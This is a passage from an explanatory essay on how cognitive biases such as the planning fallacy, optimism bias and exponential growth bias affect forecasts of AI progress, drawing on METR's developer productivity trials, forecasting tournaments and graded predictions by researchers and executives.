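The planning fallacy is expecting one's own project to take less time than similar projects have taken, even when one knows how long they took. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported the best-known demonstration in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days. Their estimates averaged 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The theses actually took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than the average worst-case estimate, and only about 30% of the students finished by their best-guess date.

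Buehler, Griffin and Ross also looked for the cause of this optimism by having people think aloud while predicting. Most talked about the steps ahead, and few mentioned how earlier projects had gone. Having students recall past projects did not help by itself. The optimism went away only when they also had to connect those memories with the task at hand. People predicting when somebody else would finish were not too optimistic and, if anything, expected the work to take longer than it did.

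Large projects overrun too. In a 2002 paper, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier later examined 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%.

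Flyvbjerg and his colleagues attributed these figures to the promoters of transport projects, who they said understate costs to win approval. They argued that honest errors, like those of the thesis students, should have shrunk with experience. Overruns can also occur without bias or dishonesty. Suppose ten railway plans would each cost $1 billion, and honest engineers estimate them at anything from $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion. A government that builds the three with the lowest estimates will overspend on all of them, even though the ten estimates were right on average.

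The same doubts apply to what AI companies say about their own plans. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, published by The Indian Express in November 2026, reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, which was then 16 months away. If OpenAI underestimates by the same factor as the thesis students, 55.5 / 33.9 = 1.64, the remaining work will take 26 months and end in January 2029. The factor is only an illustration, because a research programme with thousands of staff is very different from an honours thesis, but a ten-month delay is small compared with the decades that separate published AI timelines.

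Outsiders who forecast AI are not predicting their own projects, so the planning fallacy gives no reason to think their dates are too early. It does apply to companies' forecasts of their own safety work. A company that expects to have safeguards ready before its next model may be too optimistic about both dates, and the danger depends on which is delayed longer.

### Optimism about one's own risks

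In 1980, Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 life events with their classmates'. On average, they thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. The usual reading is that most people are too optimistic, because a class as a whole can't have better chances than its own average.

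Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that a group can look too optimistic even when everyone in it judges their own risk correctly. Suppose five students in a class of 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The average risk is 5%. The 95 healthy students correctly say that their risk is below average, and the other five correctly say that theirs is above it. If they answer in percentage points, the answers cancel, because 95 × (−5) + 5 × 95 = 0. But many studies use a short scale, say from −3 for "much less likely than average" to +3 for "much more likely". If the 95 choose −1 and the five choose +3, the mean is (−95 + 15) / 100 = −0.8, and the class looks optimistic. Small samples make this worse, since about 36% of random samples of 20 people from a population like this will include nobody who gets the disease.

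Real students don't know their futures, but some know that they smoke or that their parents had heart disease, so the same distortion will affect their answers to some degree. Harris and Hahn argued that this method can't show whether people are realistic, without claiming that they are.

In a 2011 study by Tali Sharot and her colleagues, people estimated their own chance of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, saw how often each happens to people like them, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the actual rate was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. This would explain why people stay optimistic even after learning the facts.

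Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others objected in 2016 that the method mislabels some news. A man might think the average risk of an illness is 40% but put his own at 20%, because he is slim and doesn't smoke. He learns that the average is really 30%. For him this is good news, and he sensibly lowers his own estimate to 15%. The experimenter compares 30% with the man's first estimate of 20%, counts the news as bad, and concludes that he refused to accept it. Shah and his colleagues showed that simulated people who reasoned perfectly would look biased on this test, and they found no reliable optimism in their own corrected experiments. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry remained in their data after they allowed for the objection. The dispute is unresolved, so neither line of work yet provides a sound basis for estimating the size of optimism bias. The evidence from the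 thesis students is stronger, because Buehler, Griffin and Ross checked each prediction against the day the student finished.

None of this carries over easily to fears about AI. Extinction would kill everybody, so people can't rate their own risk below their neighbours', which is the comparison Weinstein's method requires. AI companies can make such comparisons, and each may think its own models are safer than its rivals' on average. But most of them could be right, since three out of four companies can be safer than average if the fourth is much more dangerous.

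### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested optimism about AI coding tools directly, by collecting programmers' predictions and then measuring the results. The 16 programmers in this randomised trial regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers completed 246 jobs between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

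Before starting, the developers expected a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. After finishing all their jobs, they believed such a job had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119.

Sixteen developers is a small group, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. But even if the true slowdown was 2%, the developers were wrong by 22 percentage points about work they had just done themselves. They misjudged the effect of the tool even though they could tell long jobs from short ones. Their predictions of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

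Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The projects were large and old, the developers already knew them very well, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it had written. The fifth explanation was the developers' optimism about AI. They did not have to use it on the tasks that allowed it, so a developer who had judged the tool correctly could have ignored it whenever it would slow her down.

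Some developers may have been happy to work more slowly because it was easier. A few said that working with AI took less effort, and two easy hours can feel shorter than a hard hour and a half. Becker and colleagues' evidence on this was unclear. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain why the developers' impressions were so far from the measurements.

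Outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers. Becker and colleagues described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%, and the machine learning specialists said 38%. The planning fallacy can't explain their error, because the project wasn't their own. The technology effect might, but the experts may also have reasoned well from earlier experiments that turned out not to resemble this one. Those experiments had found that AI saved 21% and 56% of the time on coding exercises that researchers had made up, and 38% is about midway between them.

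### After the tools improved

The trial is old by the standards of AI. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten of the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

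METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most. Other developers let AI agents work on several things at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

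Expectations about AI now seem to point in the right direction. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These estimates are rough, and the data have all the faults METR describes, but they suggest the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

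People's estimates of how much AI helps them have meanwhile become very large. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. On questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, which METR thinks matter more, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive dashboard for their data.

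METR has some reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be more enthusiastic about AI than most. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking the staff were closer to the truth because they knew about the first trial, but accepts that they may have overcorrected.

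Estimates from inside Anthropic are higher still. The Decoder reports that 130 employees surveyed in March 2026 estimated a median fourfold gain in output from the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower and cited METR's research on developers' overestimates. By October, staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express.

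METR found that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, based partly on benchmark scores, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The gap between 12 and 1.9 does not measure the employees' optimism, because the two numbers measure different things. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times as fast and does not speed up the other half, the whole project goes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence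 Anthropic withheld from the public had more than one plausible interpretation.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Hinton made the forecast about radiologists that Cantrill holds against him. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten years.

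Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten in 2026. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's forecast that software would do better than radiologists may be fair for some kinds of scan, even if the dates were wrong. His advice to stop training radiologists ignored the rest of their work, as Cantrill noted, and also assumed that hospitals, regulators and insurers would let software read scans alone. Students who took the advice in 2016 would have given up a career in which demand kept growing. Hinton also called his forecast "completely obvious", which is a claim of near certainty, so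 he was overconfident as well as early.

### When people expect too little

People can also be too pessimistic about new tools. In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) had 48 people trace a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror, a task that is frustrating at first but soon gets easier. Participants predicted how many stars they would trace correctly in each of four five-minute rounds, tried the task for two minutes, and predicted again. Before the trial, they were overconfident about the first round, expecting to trace 8.5 stars when they managed only 5.8. But they underestimated the fourth round, in which they traced 17.3. They had predicted 13.7 for that round before the trial, and the frustrating trial lowered their prediction to 7.9.

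The same thing happened, less dramatically, with an unfamiliar keyboard layout. Students expected to type 32 words in the first round but typed 17. They then predicted 20 words for the next round and typed 22. In another experiment, the price students put on the keyboard fell from $8.30 to $6.58 once they had tried it. Billeter and colleagues think that someone struggling through each step of a task can't easily imagine doing it automatically.

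Warnings hardly helped in one version of the star task. Billeter and colleagues told participants about both errors and reminded them of the second just after the practice. Participants' average prediction for the first round rose only from 5.3 stars to 5.4, and they then traced 8.3.

Someone who gives up on an AI tool after an afternoon may therefore be underestimating how useful it could become to her. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that keep doubling, may also lead her to underestimate how fast the tool will improve. METR's developers did not become pessimistic in this way. After months of being slower with AI, they still thought it had made them faster. One likely reason is that a programmer who has just finished a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, whereas anyone can count stars. It is also unclear whether practice would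 have helped them. The 44% who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

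## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the predicted dates that have passed were too early. More recently, researchers have asked people to predict AI's scores on particular tests a year or two ahead, and many of those forecasts were too low. These errors don't offset each other, because predicting when human-level AI will arrive is very different from predicting a score on a maths test.

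### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied the older forecasts. They used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If someone had predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, since the list had about as many of one as of the other.

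The method reduces each prediction to a single year, which discards the predictor's uncertainty. Someone who said "between 2020 and 2080" and someone who said "2050, almost certainly" both count as 2050, so the database can't show whether the predictors were calibrated. It does show that their predictions were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI predictions. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death, so the pattern did not hold. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, soon enough for a researcher's work to matter but too late for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. They found weak support for this one, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25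 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, turned out to be a mistake. They had counted 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in that 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It recorded how the predictor had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, so the "non-experts" included experts who had given arguments instead of relying on their reputation. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

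Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation, for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Researchers working on general AI expected it sooner than the other groups did, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. These researchers may have expected it sooner because they knew more, or because people who think it is a century away are unlikely to spend their careers on it.

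Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 whose dates had already passed, and found a similar pattern. This result still holds after the correction, but it rests on only 15 predictions. Repeatedly predicting "twenty years" is not necessarily a mistake. If human-level AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait would be twenty years in 1960 and still twenty years in 2010. But a forecaster who believed this should also give a 13% chance of arrival within four years and a 25% chance of a wait longer than forty, so it would be a mistake to name a single year with confidence.

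Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor record is that nobody forecasting human-level AI can practise and learn from the results, and it doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. They also distinguish "grind", which is a known kind of work, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Project managers can estimate how long grind will take, especially on somebody else's project, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many predictors have argued that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's processing speed. That is a forecast of grind, so it is sound only if AI needs no new ideas.

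### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Short-range forecasts are easier to score, and the best test of them with both experts and proven forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects like AI, climate and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted participants to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and specialists then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, before the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another round of debate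 and revision. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about AI's performance on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI was tested on | Superforecasters | Specialists |
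|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the product of the specialists' four probabilities to the product of the superforecasters' four. But the same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

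The participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore come partly from a general habit of expecting more from technology. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found that experts had underestimated how fast the costs of energy technologies would fall.

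Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Apart from educated members of the public, who did far worse, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

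The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that hardly change. Someone who expects little to change will have a good overall record on such questions and still be badly wrong about the few things that change fast, which included AI.

The Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

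### Other forecasts of AI test scores

Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Their median forecast for MATH a year later was about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters in a follow-up contest also guessed too low for 2023, even though they knew about the first surprise. It adds that AI experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did, the opposite of the tournament result.

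One large set of forecasts shows no such bias. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published an analysis of a tournament on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts. For each question, the analyst took the probability the crowd had given to AI doing no better than it actually did. These probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the crowd was unbiased, and bunch near 1 if it was too pessimistic about AI. Across all the questions, the analyst detected no departure from an even spread. However, the analysis used the crowd's predictions from just before each question closed, when people had already seen the latest news, and a test like this can miss a moderate bias.

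The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that collects numerical forecasts from computer scientists, economists, other AI experts, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, but the outcomes of some are already known.

At the end of 2025, panel members forecast the best score on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This looks like a large miss, since the model reached the 2030 figure almost at once, but the test is small and its problems change.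 A commenter noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of 15, while earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The experts' 2026 forecast was therefore off by about three problems.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

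The panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose between mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact something like electricity's, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecaster in each group gives it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median date is now 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

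### Forecasts by people who expect rapid progress

People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance fast have forecast benchmark results better. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, most of whom had found it through X or a newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

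| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

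These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, and two of the five medians were almost exactly right. Not all the forecasters started from the same scores, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and it raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. Those who missed on Cybench had often ignored the trend and reasoned that hacking competitions were hard, or that companies would not want to publish good scores.

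The forecasters did worse on what happened outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, though this is only one event and OpenAI was grading its own models.

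Cotra, who came third in this survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was "somewhat too bullish about benchmarks scores and much too bearish about AI revenue". She overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score appeared about a week after she submitted her forecast. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion that was months out of date. She nearly quadrupled that figure, and doing the same to the better figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which is still a fifth too low.

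In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She also predicted that METR's time horizon, measured at 50% success, would reach 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. In August she reviewed the ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had finished two Pokémon games, and several had got full marks at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, so two of the easier tasks were done and another probably was. No AI had planned a wedding. She thought a proof worthy of a top mathematics journal had arrived "in spirit", though AI still wrote too badly to explain one well.

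Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But the number of tasks completed by August doesn't by itself mean that her probabilities were wrong. If they were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by December, and the August count was consistent with that. She also said that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Two AI models helped her with the scoring.

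The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which is a much more detailed forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the group raised to about 75% in July 2026. An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the predicted pace, or in December 2027 at 75%. If the pace holds, this grading implies that *AI 2027* was too fast by months rather than decades.

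These averages combine errors in both directions. The authors had greatly overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programming. In a reply to a reader, they explained that METR's trial with experienced developers had not come out when they wrote, and that their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally given for the start of that year, according to AI Futures Project. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, they said that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said in the autumn of 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The grading so far cannot test that part of the scenario, because it is still in the future.

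### Executives and loud predictions

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

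Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might well match humans by 2030, so the result fits his own view, although he says he too underestimated progress. He also chose a period when AI advanced unusually fast, and a comparison over the 1970s would have looked different.

The company leaders' forecasts did worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions. The site had settled five predictions by August 2026. AI did win olympiad gold by 2025, but it had not replaced radiologists, as Hinton predicted it would. It also had not written 90% of code by the end of 2025, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted it would, or become smarter than any human by then, as Elon Musk predicted. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which the site also counts as a miss.

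One in five is a poor record, but the site picks the predictions that attracted the most attention, and modest ones rarely do. It also marks each prediction right or wrong, so one that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never comes true. This explains much of the difference between the site's results and those of Todd, who measures how late the events were.

### Exponential growth bias

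Exponential growth bias may explain why forecasts of AI come out too low. Suppose the longest job an AI can do doubles every four months and has just gone from half an hour to one hour. After two years, or six more doublings, it will be 64 hours. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining half an hour every four months will expect 4 hours.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed people a few years' values of a pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and asked them to guess a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five more years would take the index to roughly 22,000. The guesses were far too low. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to answer below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. The errors were larger when the series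 grew faster.

Researchers have found the same error in other settings. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found it in 1979 when they showed people pictures of a growing pond weed instead of numbers. In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported that American households underestimated compound interest, and that those who underestimated it more borrowed more and saved less. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans tended to think of the coronavirus's spread as linear. Correcting people did help in this case, since those who learned of the mistake were more willing to support social distancing.

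Exponential growth bias is real and large, but it explains several of the wrong forecasts poorly. A score on MATH cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%, and a gold medal isn't a quantity. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue even though many of them explicitly multiplied, assuming it would double or triple each year. The companies' revenue grew about 4.8 times. Those who multiplied chose too small a multiple, which a person without exponential growth bias could easily do.

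LEAP's time-horizon forecasts fit the bias better. The median superforecaster expected the horizon at 80% success to go from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.5 hours by December, and to reach eight hours in 2028. A straight line through the first two figures reaches eight hours in the middle of 2028. If the horizon instead kept doubling at the implied rate of about once every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median expert gave 2030, later than even the straight line gives. But these are medians of answers to different questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. A forecaster who understands doubling could also expect progress to slow, for instance because companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on computers.

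Extrapolating a doubling is also risky because a small error in the assumed pace grows exponentially over time. If an AI can do one-hour jobs now and that length doubles every seven months, it will manage 11-hour jobs after two years. A forecaster who assumed a doubling every four months would predict 64-hour jobs, which is nearly six times too high.

### Other reasons for the low forecasts

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. This is a good habit because most things change slowly, which is also why the no-change rule has been successful. But it will make them wrong about the rare technology that takes off. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 to an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 may have been reasonable, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. But bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation each time forecasters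 underestimate AI after learning that earlier forecasts were too low. In late 2025, when LEAP's experts forecast scores, they already had several years of such underestimates to use as a base rate.

Unclear questions also caused some of the errors. The AI Digest asked for annualised revenue, which is December's revenue times twelve. Someone who took it to mean the total for the year would have given a much lower number, and Cotra at first thought she had made this mistake. Epoch AI found 33 written explanations of revenue forecasts, of which nine clearly referred to the annualised figure and two to the total for the year, so the misunderstanding probably explains only a little of the error.

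A more important cause may be that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Companies train models to do well on popular tests. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years and that researchers have found test questions in training data. A forecaster who correctly predicted models' abilities could therefore still predict too low a score. But a question about a score has a definite answer, and a good forecaster should allow for training to the test, as some of the AI Digest's respondents did.

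The gap between benchmark scores and real work affects what the scores imply about transformative AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. The length of task that AI completed reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. He thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. Naam relies on a few months of data from two companies, and uses little from Anthropic because it has published less. His evidence also can't explain why revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected, since customers don't pay for benchmark scores.

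These two kinds of evidence affect AI timelines in opposite ways. If forecasters keep underestimating the scores, their dates for transformative AI may be too late, but if the scores keep overstating practical ability, dates derived from them will be too early. Nobody has yet measured both effects on the same forecasts, so it is unclear which is larger.

### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara is credited with the maxim that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The maxim is a popular explanation of AI hype because a critic can use it to dismiss current excitement while still taking the technology seriously.

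Exponential growth bias alone cannot produce this pattern, because a straight line drawn from the right starting point is too low at every later date. The pattern requires a second mistake, such as taking an impressive demonstration for a finished product. Suppose the AI in the earlier example can do one-hour jobs, but a forecaster who has seen a good demonstration believes it can already do eight-hour jobs and will gain half an hour every four months. After a year she expects it to do 9.5-hour jobs when it can do 8-hour ones, so her forecast is still too high. After 16 months she expects 10-hour jobs when it can do 16-hour ones, so her forecast is now too low.

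The short-run record for AI is mixed. Musk and Altman overestimated what AI would do in 2025, and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. But forecasters underestimated most of the benchmark results one to three years ahead, and revenue one year ahead. Revenue is a better test of Amara's maxim than benchmark scores are, because the maxim is about a technology's effects.

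The long-range AI forecasts whose dates have passed mostly contradict the maxim that people underestimate technology in the long run. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was too optimistic about a period that most people would call the long run. Because the maxim gives no dates, a defender could always reply that the long run is longer, perhaps sixty or eighty years. The dates in today's longer forecasts, such as LEAP's median of 2050, have not yet arrived, so the claim that people underestimate AI in the long run remains a prediction.

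## What makes people overestimate or underestimate catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe can rarely be checked against outcomes, so most of the evidence on them comes from psychology. Psychologists have studied how people judge dangers with known statistics, such as diseases and accidents, and how people react to risks in experiments. Some findings suggest that people will overestimate the danger from AI, and others that they will underestimate it. Few researchers have tested either idea on AI itself.

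### Judging causes of death

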